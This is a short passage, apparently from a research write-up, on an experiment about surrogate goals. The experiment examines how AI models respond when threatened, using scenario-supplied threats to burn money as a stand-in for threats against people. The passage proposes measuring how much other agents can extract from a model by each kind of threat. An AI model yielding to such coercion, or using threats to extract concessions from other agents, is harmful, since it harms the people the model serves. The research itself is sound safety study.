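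Most importantly, the experiment tested how victims respond to threats, not which threats threateners choose. The scenarios supplied the surrogate threats, so no threatener had to be convinced that the victim cared about burnt money, and none could threaten something else instead. The researchers suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from a model with each kind of threat. If those agents could also choose between the two kinds, the experiment would show whether a surrogate goal draws threats away from people.
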